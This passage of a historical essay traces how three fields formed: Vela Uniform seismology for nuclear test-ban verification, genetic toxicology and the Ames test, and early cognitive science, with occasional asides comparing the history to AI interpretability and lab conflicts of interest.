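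The delegations also argued about muffled explosions. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, had calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Fedorov at first refused to discuss the theory, and a colleague of his suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. Small British experiments with TNT supported the Americans. The physicist Hans Bethe helped to present the theory even though it weakened the case for the test ban he wanted. But the factor of 300 was too high. An American panel had already put the likely reduction at about tenfold, and the method now looks much less practical than it did in 1963.

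Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the US government had told American scientists to stress disagreement. With data from so few explosions, a scientist could honestly choose the assumptions that suited his government, a problem that more data might have fixed.

### The Berkner panel and Vela Uniform

Washington had already started to look for more data. In December 1958 Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, had appointed a panel of seismologists, physicists and others under Lloyd Berkner, and it met within two weeks. The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) pointed out that the Geneva system relied mainly on a single phenomenon, first motion. It reviewed thirteen other possibilities and picked out four:

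- analysing the slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface
- placing unmanned stations between the manned ones
- using about 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10
- putting seismometers in deep boreholes

The panel also thought that seismology had received weaker support than many other sciences. In March it asked for a research programme that the government would treat as "a single package, centrally directed and funded", according to the State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959). Existing university, private and government laboratories would still do much of the work. The panel proposed spending about $18 million a year on research and equipment, plus $12 million in each of two years on test explosions.

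The government gave the job to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The Atomic Energy Commission was not an option because some of its leaders bitterly opposed any limit on testing. According to a history that ARPA commissioned in the 1970s, the agency took on the work in September 1959 and issued its first order a month later, nine months after the panel first met.

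Vela Uniform was the part of the programme that dealt with underground tests. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, reported that its funding began at $10 million in the 1960 fiscal year and then rose to about $66 million a year, making it the country's largest project for studying the Earth. The ARPA history gives lower figures for the agency's own budget, about $8 million and then about $40 million for all of Vela, so the higher rate may include planned spending or money from other agencies. Either way, the field's annual funding jumped from less than a million dollars to tens of millions.

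The money paid for several times as much basic research as before, standard instruments for stations around the world, prototype detection stations and a series of test explosions. ARPA also invited proposals from anyone with a promising idea, including foreign organisations. The official goal was to markedly improve the detection and identification of explosions within two years. George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian, told the officials in charge that the president wanted better detection and would not be satisfied with a careful account of why it was difficult.

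### Detecting and locating an event

A monitor first has to detect a signal, which means picking it out of the constant small movements of the ground. One way is to average the records of many seismometers placed close together. They all record the same wave, but the noise differs from one to another and partly cancels. If the noise were completely independent, averaging $n$ instruments would improve the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so going from 10 to 100 would improve it by

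$$\sqrt{100/10} \approx 3.2$$

The Panel on Seismic Improvement expected groups of seismometers to improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5, which would be consistent with neighbouring instruments picking up some of the same noise. Seismometers in deep boreholes soon improved the ratio by a factor of five to ten.

The monitor then has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no station more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had detected Rainier. After scientists objected, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres, because a station in Alaska had recorded a signal at the right time. But the Alaskan record contained many other wiggles of about the same size over 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day send out waves comparable to Rainier's, so one station's record is weak evidence until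 a seismologist has matched it with others.

Once several stations have timed the same P-wave, a seismologist can calculate where it started if she knows how fast it travelled. Suppose a station is 800 kilometres from an explosion, and she knows when the explosion happened and assumes the wave travelled at 8 kilometres per second. If it really travelled at 8.2, it arrived after 97.6 seconds instead of 100, and she places the explosion about 20 kilometres too close to the station. In 1960 the Soviet government proposed to allow an inspection only if the stations could narrow the location to 200 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 8 kilometres.

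The United States exposed this problem in December 1961 when it set off Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico. Seismologists knew the exact place and depth, which gave them ground truth for checking their methods. The location they calculated was so far off that the true site would have fallen outside the area open to inspection. They also estimated the depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was actually about 350 metres. Nobody can drill that deep, so a monitor would have classified the explosion as an earthquake.

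Seismic waves travel through the crust at different speeds in different regions. Seismologists could correct for these differences where they had a known explosion, but they had none in most of the Soviet Union. Researchers who test interpretability methods on neural networks with known contents face the same difficulty when they apply those methods to networks whose contents nobody knows.

Known explosions also showed that magnitude meant different things in different places. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to be about 20 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada. At the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, the relation turned out to be

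$$M = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y$$

Setting $M$ to 4.75 gives $\log_{10} Y = 0.4$, or about 2.5 kilotons. The proposed treaty would therefore have restricted Soviet tests about four times as tightly as American ones, though neither government knew this.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

First motion proved a poor test for small events, because the P-wave often grows gradually out of the noise and nobody can tell whether the first movement was up or down. Seismologists found a better method by comparing two kinds of wave. An earthquake produces P-waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, and slower waves that travel along the surface. Explosions produce much weaker surface waves than shallow earthquakes with P-waves of the same size, partly because an explosion is brief and starts in a small space, whereas an earthquake moves rock along a whole fault.

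Seismologists express this by giving each event two magnitudes, $m_b$ from its body waves (mainly the P-wave) and $M_s$ from its surface waves. Take Longshot, an American nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands in 1965. An earthquake with the same $m_b$ would be expected to have an $M_s$ of about 6.1. Longshot's was 3.9. Since magnitudes are logarithmic, the ratio of the surface-wave amplitudes is

$$10^{\,6.1-3.9} = 10^{2.2} \approx 160$$

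so the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times weaker than those of a comparable earthquake. Few cases are that clear. In a set of Nevada events that seismologists analysed in 1971, the average gap was 0.8 units, or a factor of about six. Individual events scatter around the average, so the method works only if the scatter is too small to make the two groups overlap. In Nevada they stayed apart down to below magnitude 4.

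The comparison requires every station to measure quick and slow waves accurately and in the same way. When the Americans and Soviets argued over the two largest underground tests of 1958, fewer than thirty of the stations that had recorded them were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. Vela paid for a World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network of about 125 stations in some forty countries. Every station used the same instruments and recorded continuously on photographic paper in a standard format, and repair teams visited about every six months to keep the instruments calibrated. A later head of the programme told ARPA's historians that the job seemed "the dullest thing you can imagine" but had been very important.

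According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, American teams had installed 52 of the systems by the end of 1962. The growing network's records were good enough to apply the method routinely to events of magnitude 4.5 and above anywhere in the world. A later study of such events identified 90 per cent as earthquakes from their depth or their location well out at sea, and classified the rest by comparing the two magnitudes.

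The Berkner panel had already put surface waves first on its list in January 1959, and conservatively estimated that they could be used to identify a quarter of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. But the panel had only a few records, from instruments not designed for the purpose. On 1 June 1963, James Brune and colleagues at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than those from the explosions.

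### The treaty and the science

Six weeks later, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to conclude a treaty. The Americans made a last attempt at a comprehensive ban and tried to arrange for Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, to meet Soviet seismologists. They heard that all of them were away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the air, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

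Vela did influence the talks before they ended. Earlier estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. Newer data lowered the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40, and for those above magnitude 4 from 600 to 170. With fewer earthquakes to mistake for bombs, the United States could ask for fewer inspections. It had wanted twenty a year on Soviet territory in 1961. By early 1963 it would accept eight to ten, but Khrushchev offered two or three.

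Richards and Zavales think that the apparent weakness of seismology did much to prevent a comprehensive ban, and that by the late 1960s the field had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. They also estimate that the network proposed at Geneva, which the negotiators gave up on, could have monitored events down to about magnitude 3, roughly ten times better than the stated requirement.

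But the later history suggests that better seismology alone would not have produced a full ban in 1963. President Kennedy doubted that he could get one through the Senate, where opponents of any restriction on testing had influential support. Even after the science improved, countries did not agree on the text of a comprehensive treaty until 1996. Efforts to bring a full ban formally into effect are now in their seventh decade, according to an interview in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*.

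The research did make later agreements easier to check. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. ARPA called its work essential to that treaty, although a history it commissioned considered the claim virtually impossible to test. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* (Jih, 2024), a talk by a State Department official, credits the programme with providing the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations. The 1996 treaty has its own network, whose 50 primary seismic stations can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.

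The standard network helped earth science sooner. In the 1960s geologists were debating whether the Earth's surface consists of large moving plates, and the network let them map earthquakes far more precisely than before. The maps showed narrow belts of earthquakes along the edges of the plates. In 1967 Lynn Sykes, also at Lamont, used first motions from the network to show that, along fractures that cross the mid-ocean ridges, the sea floor slips in the direction the new theory predicted. First motion worked well for large earthquakes with clear signals, though it had failed to identify small explosions.

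### What military money did to seismology

Barth reports that in the early 1960s the Department of Defense raised government funding for seismological research more than thirtyfold, turning a small academic discipline into "a major academic-industrial-military endeavor". A committee of the National Academy of Sciences likewise credited Vela Uniform with driving and paying for much of the field's growth. The ARPA history calls seismology before Vela "a primitive field" whose few outstanding researchers had not been working on the problems that mattered most to a test ban. The new money increased the number of researchers and changed what they worked on.

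Military funding also brought secrecy. The United States told host countries that the standard network was a contribution to basic seismology, but did not tell them its full surveillance purpose. Vela's own staff had trouble getting classified data from the military organisation that already monitored foreign tests. Sykes, who joined the American negotiating team in 1974, recalled that two people controlled virtually all the information on how to estimate the yields of Soviet explosions from seismic measurements. Few outsiders could correct their mistakes.

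The Department of Defense also had a conflict of interest, because it wanted to keep testing weapons while it paid for research on whether a ban could be verified. AI laboratories that do near-term safety work on their own models have a similar conflict. The ARPA history found little sign that this corrupted the research, but judged that it probably influenced which results received attention. ARPA studied and publicised many ways of evading a ban, but said fairly little about their limits. For example, it often mentioned that loose, dry soil muffles an explosion, but seldom that the Soviet Union probably had too little deep soil of this kind to hide a large test.

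The conflict became public after a meeting of seismologists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1970. An ARPA programme manager who favoured a test ban wrote an optimistic summary of the meeting, and the *Washington Post* exaggerated it, reporting that scientists could now identify the smallest tests. ARPA tried to withdraw the summary and issued a more cautious one. Three participants from the University of California at San Diego said the original represented their views better, though most participants took no public side. Senator Clifford Case proposed moving the whole programme to the government's arms control agency, but the Senate rejected the proposal 45 to 33 in May 1972.

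The arms control agency had not wanted the programme, whose budget of about $10 million was as large as the agency's own. The Department of Defense had been planning to end the research by 1974. To defeat Case's amendment, the department had to promise the Senate that the research would continue.

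## Genetic toxicology: a discipline created to protect the public

In the 1960s, some geneticists worried that everyday chemicals might be damaging human genes. A government had funded seismologists because it needed an answer from them, but these geneticists first had to persuade the government that their question mattered. In 1966 "genetic toxicology" meant nothing to biologists. By 1976 the field had societies in North America, Europe and Asia, several journals and regular training courses, and Congress had just included genetic damage in the law on new chemicals.

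Genetic toxicologists study how chemicals and other outside agents damage genes and chromosomes, and test products for that damage. An agent that causes mutations is called a mutagen. In *Chemical Consequences*, Frickel (2004) draws on the founders' papers and interviews with many of them to argue that scientists created the field by organising a social movement. The case fits the general theory of such movements that he published with Neil Gross a year later, but it is not an independent test because Frickel co-wrote the theory. He calls the field an "interdiscipline". It has societies, journals, jobs and standard methods, but when he wrote, no American university had a regular department of genetic toxicology.

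### From research tool to public hazard

In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson discovered in Edinburgh that a chemical, mustard gas, can cause mutations. For the next 25 years geneticists mostly used such chemicals as tools for altering genes and seeing what changed. Auerbach later said she had not felt inspired to test chemicals one after another, because it would have meant testing chemists' hypotheses, "and where would be the fun of that?" Researchers also grouped themselves by organism, and fruit fly laboratories seldom compared results with laboratories that studied bacteria.

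A few geneticists had worried earlier. Lederberg (1997), in *Some Early Stirrings (1950 ff.) of Concern About Environmental Mutagens*, reprinted letters that he and the geneticist Hermann Muller had exchanged on the subject in 1950. But the argument that caught on came from James Crow of the University of Wisconsin, in a 1968 article for general readers called "Chemical Risk to Future Generations". Toxicologists looked for harm to the animal that received the chemical, but a weak mutagen might leave that animal healthy and harm its descendants, and the harm might be too thinly spread for any doctor or hospital to notice. A food additive that caused one extra harmful mutation in every 10,000 births would affect 350 children a year in a country with 3.5 million annual births, about as many as the United States had then.

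Crow recommended a registry of data on chemical mutagens, routine screening of chemicals, better and cheaper tests, and a programme to monitor mutations in human populations. Little in the article was new to specialists. According to Frickel, it mattered because other scientists borrowed its arguments, and often its wording, for lectures, newspaper columns and testimony to Congress.

### Hollaender and the new society

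Alexander Hollaender ran the Biology Division at the Atomic Energy Commission's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 1946 to 1966. He made it a world centre for research on how radiation affects living things, and by 1965 it had about 250,000 mice. After stepping down, he stayed on as an adviser in charge of symposia and international activities, so the laboratory was now paying him to organise scientists. Oak Ridge also had a reason to want a new subject, because federal support for basic research fell by 10 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1971 and Congress was turning towards work with visible health benefits.

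In September 1968 forty biologists met in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and decided to form the Environmental Mutagen Society (EMS), which began work early in 1969. Starting it took little more than a hurried survey of colleagues, 110 shares of oil company stock from Hollaender's friends at a foundation, and help from his lawyer. Frickel thinks someone less well connected could almost certainly have started it too, but that building a field around it was much harder.

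The founders set dues at $10 a year and soon stopped requiring specialist training in genetics. Membership rose from 87 in June 1969 to 452 a year later. The 276 members listed in December 1969 came from 31 kinds of department, and 44 of them worked in industrial laboratories. The leaders were a narrower group. Of the 24 officers and councillors in August 1970, 13 worked for government institutions, and about 70 per cent were between 40 and 55 years old. Most were established geneticists with secure jobs, so they risked little by campaigning, and officials were likely to respond to them.

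### Training and data without university departments

The society had no departments to train its recruits, and few scientists had studied both genetics and toxicology in any depth. Its leaders therefore turned to short courses, much as Delbrück had for phage research. In 1971 a three-day workshop at Brown University introduced geneticists, toxicologists and medical researchers to four kinds of test. The society's treasurer, Marvin Legator of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed a month-long course with lectures in the morning and laboratory work in the afternoon. Nobody funded it, but week-long courses ran fairly regularly in Italy, Canada, Britain, India and the United States.

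The Environmental Mutagen Information Center at Oak Ridge carried out Crow's first recommendation. Its small staff under Heinrich Malling collected papers on chemical mutagens, condensed the results into standard tables and put them in a computer database. In 1972 it received 222 requests for information, mostly from researchers but also from city governments and high school students. The service was free for everyone, including companies.

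The journal *Mutation Research*, founded in 1964, also added three separately published sections between 1973 and 1976, one of them for test results, including negative ones. Its subject index had 35 entries for chemical mutagens in 1968 and 361 in 1972. Frickel also counted conferences, workshops, new societies and similar events, and found fewer than two a year from 1964 to 1968, twelve in 1969, and an average of thirteen a year after that until 1976.

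Researchers abroad followed within months. The geneticist Frits Sobels led the founding of a European society in 1970, according to its successor, EEMGS. Groups formed in Japan, Germany and Italy in 1971, and an international association in 1973. *Genes and Environment* traces the Japanese group's expertise to laboratories that had studied the genetic effects of radiation after the atomic bombings. Like Oak Ridge, these laboratories already had the organisms and methods, and needed only to replace the radiation with chemicals.

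### Campaigning while staying neutral

The founders wanted to change policy. Samuel Epstein of Harvard Medical School told a Senate subcommittee in 1971 that three expert committees in eighteen months had recommended compulsory mutation tests for food additives and pesticides, and that regulators had done nothing. In 1972 the society set up a committee to try to extend the Delaney Clause, the law that barred food additives found to cause cancer, to cover mutagens as well. Another committee of seventeen members reviewed the evidence and published recommendations for research and regulation in *Science* in 1975.

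In public, however, the society presented itself as a source of impartial information. When the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked for information, Hollaender proposed to reply that the society would serve as a "resource facility" and would not help develop any action programme. The society's methods committee advised it not to endorse any laboratory or test. The society also had a legal reason for caution, because its tax-exempt status limited its political activity.

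Neutrality still allowed industry to participate. Hollaender thought companies would resist regulation less if they took part from the beginning, and chemical and drug firms gave about $6,000 towards the second annual conference. Some academic scientists complained, but Frickel found little sign of lasting conflict in the archives. By 1974 the members had elected two scientists from for-profit firms to executive office.

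This was what Gieryn called boundary-work, and it seems to have worked. In 1972 the FDA and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences committed large sums to the information centre. Frickel compares Japan, where a representative of the mutagen society reported that left-wing parties' use of environmental issues against the government had caused it serious problems. One person's remark about a country with different politics is weak evidence that the American society would have suffered the same way. But the American society depended on small yearly grants from agencies, foundations and drug companies, so it could hardly risk looking partisan. Its members did much of their campaigning by choosing what to study and, above all, by designing tests.

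### How the Ames test works

Scientists developed roughly 200 tests for mutagens between 1971 and 1986. They wanted a test fast and cheap enough to run on thousands of chemicals, but also relevant to humans, and these aims conflicted. Looking for mutations at chosen genes in mice took two or three months and cost a great deal. A test on bacteria took two or three days and cost very little, but it could miss the many chemicals that become mutagens only after an animal's liver has altered them. To address this, Legator and Malling implanted bacteria in a live animal, dosed the animal, and then recovered the bacteria. Bruce Ames, a biochemist at Berkeley, instead added ground-up liver to bacteria in a dish, which was far simpler.

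Ames used strains of *Salmonella typhimurium* in which a mutation had disabled one of the genes for making histidine, an amino acid the bacteria need to grow. A technician mixes about 100 million of these bacteria with the chemical and the liver extract and spreads them on a dish that contains only a trace of histidine. The bacteria divide a few times and stop when the histidine runs out. If a new mutation repairs the broken gene in one of them, that bacterium can make its own histidine and keeps dividing. After two days its descendants form a visible colony, so each colony marks one repair.

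Some strains have a single wrong letter in the gene, and others have a frameshift, a missing or extra letter. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so losing one letter garbles everything after it, but gaining a letter nearby makes most of the message readable again. Ames, Durston and colleagues reported in *Carcinogens are Mutagens* (1973) that liver extract turned 18 cancer-causing chemicals into potent frameshift mutagens. They proposed that these molecules are flat enough to slip between the rungs of the DNA ladder.

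Ames also made the bacteria unusually easy to mutate. In *The bacterial mutation test*, Anderson and Styles (1978) checked the strains before use for features including a defective outer coat, which lets large molecules in, and the loss of one of the cell's DNA repair systems.

A few bacteria recover by chance without any chemical, so every test needs a control. These invented counts come from three dishes per condition:

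| | Without liver extract | With liver extract |
|---|---|---|
| No chemical (control) | 28, 31, 31 (mean 30) | 33, 35, 37 (mean 35) |
| 1 microgram | 27, 32, 34 (mean 31) | 66, 70, 74 (mean 70) |
| 3 micrograms | 30, 33, 36 (mean 33) | 135, 140, 145 (mean 140) |

Without liver extract, the highest mean is 1.1 times the control, which is within the normal scatter. With the extract, the counts are 2 and 4 times the control, and a common rule treats a doubling as positive. *First-in-Class Selenium-Containing Potent Serotonin Receptor 5-HT6 Agents with a Beneficial Neuroprotective Profile* applies this rule to a possible Alzheimer's drug and reports that one of the comparison chemicals, 2-aminoanthracene, was also mutagenic only with liver extract.

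Subtracting the control count of 35 leaves 35 extra colonies at 1 microgram and 105 at 3 micrograms, which is 35 per microgram at both doses. A steady rise with dose is better evidence than a single high count, and the slope measures the chemical's potency.

### Nine carcinogens in ten

Ames's work changed what people wanted from the field. Crow and the other founders had worried mainly about mutations in sperm and eggs, which pass to later generations. But if cancer begins with mutations in ordinary body cells, a quick test for mutagens might also identify carcinogens, the chemicals that cause cancer. The usual test for carcinogens was to dose rats and mice for two years and then look for tumours.

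Joyce McCann, Ames and two colleagues published the main evidence in 1975, in *Detection of carcinogens as mutagens in the Salmonella/microsome test*. They tested about 300 chemicals and found that 156 of the 174 carcinogens (90 per cent) were mutagens, but few of the chemicals thought not to cause cancer were. The most potent mutagens were about a million times stronger than the weakest. McCann and her colleagues also warned that it is very hard to show that a chemical does not cause cancer. The results reached the public through products such as hair dyes and a flame retardant, according to Sabers en acció's *How and Why Mutagenicity Testing Became a Part of Environmental Science*.

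Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act the following year. The act included tests for mutations in its requirements for newly manufactured chemicals, and in Frickel's words "effectively created a formal market for genetic toxicology knowledge". In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency published standard procedures for the tests. No commercial laboratory in the United States had specialised in this work before the early 1970s, but a growing number of private laboratories now did it routinely, which created jobs for trained people. Companies also bought the tests for their own reasons, because a test that took days could reveal that a product was dangerous before they had spent much on developing it.

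Frickel treats the law as a result of the scientists' campaign, and there is some evidence for this, since Epstein helped draft an early version in 1970. But Congress passed many environmental laws in those years and might well have regulated chemicals without the campaign. The geneticists probably deserve more credit for the law's coverage of mutations than for the law itself.

### What the test missed

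The National Toxicology Program, which runs the American government's animal studies, made a more demanding comparison. *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (1987), by Raymond Tennant and colleagues, compared four quick tests with recent two-year studies of 73 chemicals in rats and mice. One was the Salmonella test, and the others detected mutations in mouse cells and two kinds of chromosome change in hamster cells. Each test agreed with the animal studies for only about 60 per cent of the chemicals.

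For the Salmonella test, the results were:

| | Mutagenic in Salmonella | Not mutagenic |
|---|---|---|
| Caused cancer in rodents (44) | 20 | 24 |
| Did not (29) | 4 | 25 |

The test matched the animal results for 45 of 73 chemicals, or 62 per cent, counting 20 carcinogens that tested positive and 25 non-carcinogens that tested negative. Calling all 73 carcinogens would have been right for 44 of them, or 60 per cent. The 62 per cent is not directly comparable with the 90 per cent from 1975, which was the share of carcinogens that tested positive. In 1987 that share was 20 out of 44, or 45 per cent, so the drop was larger than a comparison of 90 with 62 suggests.

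Much of the difference came from the choice of chemicals. The National Academies' *The Mutagenicity of Carcinogenic Compounds* explains that researchers first validated the test on known animal carcinogens and only later used it to screen chemicals of unknown effect. In the early 1970s, many of the well-known carcinogens were potent chemicals from a few families, and Ames had improved his strains partly by testing them on such chemicals. The government's list was closer to what a regulator faces because it included many chemicals chosen for how widely people were exposed to them.

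It also included more carcinogens that do not damage DNA directly. Some chemicals cause tumours by acting like hormones. Others kill cells, and the survivors then divide more often to replace them, with a chance of a natural copying error each time. No test for mutagens should be expected to find these. If a test catches 90 per cent of the carcinogens that work by mutation and none of the others, and a fraction $p$ of the carcinogens on a list work by mutation, it will catch

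$$0.9 \times p$$

of the list. When $p$ is close to 1, this gives the 1975 result. When $p$ is one half, it gives 45 per cent. The real proportions are not known this neatly, but the sum shows that the test could perform equally well on mutagens in both studies and still score very differently.

The animal studies are also an imperfect standard. A chemical can cause tumours in rats but not in mice, and both species receive far higher doses than people normally do. Ames came to think that fears about synthetic chemicals were exaggerated. The Science History Institute's podcast Distillations examines his change of mind.

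Combining tests did not solve the problem. A second paper, *Comparative evaluation of genetic toxicity patterns of carcinogens and noncarcinogens* (Tennant, Spalding and colleagues, 1987), reported that the other three tests could not reliably separate carcinogens from noncarcinogens among chemicals that had tested negative on the Salmonella test. A positive Salmonella result was still useful, since 20 of the 24 chemicals that tested positive caused cancer, but a negative result gave little reassurance because 24 of the 49 chemicals that tested negative were also carcinogens.

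By then the test had been part of official procedure for nine years. The early standard had helped the field a great deal, because laboratories could compare results, newcomers could learn the method in days, and companies had to pay for the work. But regulators had adopted the test based on studies that mostly checked whether it could detect known carcinogens, and people proposing standards for interpretability methods could make the same mistake. Regulators have reasonably kept the test because it is still a fast and cheap way to find mutagens. *Ames Assay Transferred from the Microtiter Plate to the Planar Assay Format* (2025) describes the international guideline that still specifies which strains to use.

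The test's success as a cancer screen also drew the field away from the question that had started it. Muller had complained to Lederberg in 1950 that cancer money was making mutation research "a tail to the cancer kite", and after 1975 this happened on a larger scale. The societies survived, and the international association had 13 member societies and about 4,000 members in 2017, according to *The general Assembly of the International Association of Environmental Mutagenesis and Genomics*. Three of Crow's four recommendations led to lasting programmes or methods within about a decade. The fourth, monitoring human populations for new mutations, was the only one that would have measured the harm he had warned about. When Frickel wrote, 36 years after Crow's article, researchers were using just one test on mammalian sperm or egg cells for that purpose.

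## Cognitive science: money, a journal and a society without a common theory

Cognitive scientists study the mind with methods from psychology, linguistics, computer science, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology. The field gained a funder, a journal and a society between 1976 and 1979, whereas molecular biologists had waited decades for their own journal. But in 2019 Rafael Núñez and five colleagues concluded in "What happened to cognitive science?" that the six disciplines had never merged into a coherent field. Several cognitive scientists replied that merging had never been the aim.

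### Thinking as computation

In the 1940s most experimental psychologists in the United States were behaviourists, who studied only behaviour because nobody can observe another person's thoughts. In *The cognitive revolution*, the psychologist George Miller (2003) recalled learning to translate his ideas about speech and hearing into behaviourist jargon because his reputation could depend on it, though by the mid-1950s he had stopped pretending to be a behaviourist.

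Miller dated the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that proved theorems in logic. The linguist Noam Chomsky described grammar as a precise system of rules, and Miller talked about the limits of short-term memory. He left feeling that psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thought were pieces of a larger whole.

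What they shared was the idea that thinking is computation over representations. A representation is a symbol, or a structure of symbols, that stands for something else. A computation changes symbols by rules that depend only on their form. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, give an example from artificial intelligence (AI) research in the 1960s. A program receives the question "Where is my pencil?" as

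$$\text{at}(\text{pencil},\, y)$$

and has to find $y$. It has two stored facts, in(pencil, desk) and at(desk, home). If it also has a rule that anything in a container is wherever the container is, it can deduce at(pencil, home). It needs no idea of what a pencil is.

Psychologists and computer scientists could work on this idea together. Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved problems, then wrote programs that used some of the same strategies, such as reasoning backwards from the goal. The link with linguistics was less successful. Chomsky's grammar derived the form of a sentence by applying transformations, rules that rearrange its underlying structure. In 1962 Miller found that people had more trouble processing and remembering sentences that needed more transformations, which suggested that the mind carries them out. Later experiments gave mixed results, and by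 1970 even researchers who favoured Chomsky thought the relation between his grammar and mental processes was more abstract than Miller's finding had suggested.

### The Sloan Foundation's hexagon

Researchers at Harvard called this work cognitive studies, and those at Carnegie-Mellon called it information-processing psychology. According to Miller, the name didn't matter until 1976, when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation became interested. The Foundation had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience, and two of its vice-presidents wanted to connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind. They chose the name "cognitive science", which had appeared in two books the year before.

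In 1977 Miller heard that a member of the Foundation's staff was thinking of recommending AI instead. He argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that the money would then go toward buying computers, and that AI was only part of a movement involving at least six disciplines. The list of six was therefore partly a result of lobbying, and the Foundation welcomed a longer list of possible recipients because it was sensitive to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment.

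The Foundation assembled a committee to report on the state of the field in 1978. It met once, in Kansas City. The members knew their own subjects and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others, and after some hours they became unwilling to judge any discipline but their own. Each summarized his or her own field, and Miller and two other editors "patched together a report". Its only figure placed the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon. The editors drew lines between 11 of the 15 possible pairs, where they thought a well-defined area of joint research already existed, such as psycholinguistics between psychology and linguistics.

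The hexagon made the field look broader than it was. Miller regarded psychology, linguistics and computer science as central and the other three as peripheral, and he later called the division into six "institutionally convenient but intellectually awkward". Abrahamsen and Bechtel write that cognitive scientists followed developments in neuroscience in these years but made no major attempt to connect their work to it. The first volume of the journal *Cognitive Science*, in 1977, had eight articles by computer scientists, six by psychologists and one by authors from both fields.

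The journal's founders came from the same two disciplines. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) describes Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak as AI researchers, and Allan Collins and Donald Norman as psychologists with strong leanings towards AI. Collins, Norman and Schank incorporated the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. The society held its first annual meeting in La Jolla that year, helped by a Sloan grant to the University of California at San Diego, and took over the journal in 1980.

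After a second committee reviewed the report, the Sloan Foundation gave grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Weaver, by contrast, had funded specific research projects over many years. Seminars and symposia flourished for several years, and many scholars learned to tolerate work in other fields, but Miller regretted that the Foundation did not follow up.

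One of the smaller grants, to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell Medical School, may have had the most lasting effect. He used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought. Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* reports that two other foundations later put $12 million into the field, including $1.2 million for each of six institutions.

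### Networks without rules

By the late 1970s, programs built from symbols and rules learned little from experience and tended to fail outside the narrow tasks their programmers had planned for. Some cognitive scientists went back to an older idea, the artificial neural network. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of simple units, each of which fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt later devised a training procedure for networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and proved that it would find a solution if one existed. But in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that for some tasks, no setting of those weights would work.

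One such task is to tell whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. With two inputs, a single unit would have to fire when exactly one is active. Call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $\theta$. The unit must stay silent when both inputs are off, so $\theta$ can't be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. Adding these gives

$$w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \geq \theta$$

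so the unit also fires when both inputs are active, which is wrong. An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is active, another detects whether both are, and a third fires if the first does and the second does not.

Rosenblatt's procedure could not train the extra layer. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues in San Diego presented backpropagation, a procedure that could. Researchers who used such networks to model the mind called themselves connectionists.

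Their best-known dispute with the symbolic theorists was about the English past tense. The symbolic theorists held that a speaker applies a rule to regular verbs (add *-ed*) and looks up irregular ones in memory, so two-year-olds who say "falled" have learned the rule and are applying it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a single network on both kinds of verb. Such a network can also produce "falled", because it extends the regular pattern to similar verbs, but nobody can point to a place where the rule is stored. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long defence of the rule in 1988.

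The argument was fierce, but the society's journal and conference accepted connectionist papers from the start, even though most of the founders had built their models from symbols. Gentner regards this as the best illustration of the field's openness. Cognitive scientists later widened the definition of a representation to include patterns of activity in a network, so both sides could still say that the mind computes over representations. But because both sides could accept this idea, it gave them little help in choosing between their theories and could hardly serve as a paradigm in Kuhn's sense.

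### What Núñez and colleagues counted

By 2010 the society's website listed 77 universities with programmes in cognitive science, according to LibreTexts' *Cognitive Science or the Cognitive Sciences?*. Núñez and his colleagues wanted to know whether these programmes and the society's main journal belonged to a single discipline. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, describes their four measures:

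- the affiliations of the authors of all 1,020 articles that *Cognitive Science* had published since 2000
- the journal's citation links with other journals in 2000, 2007 and 2014
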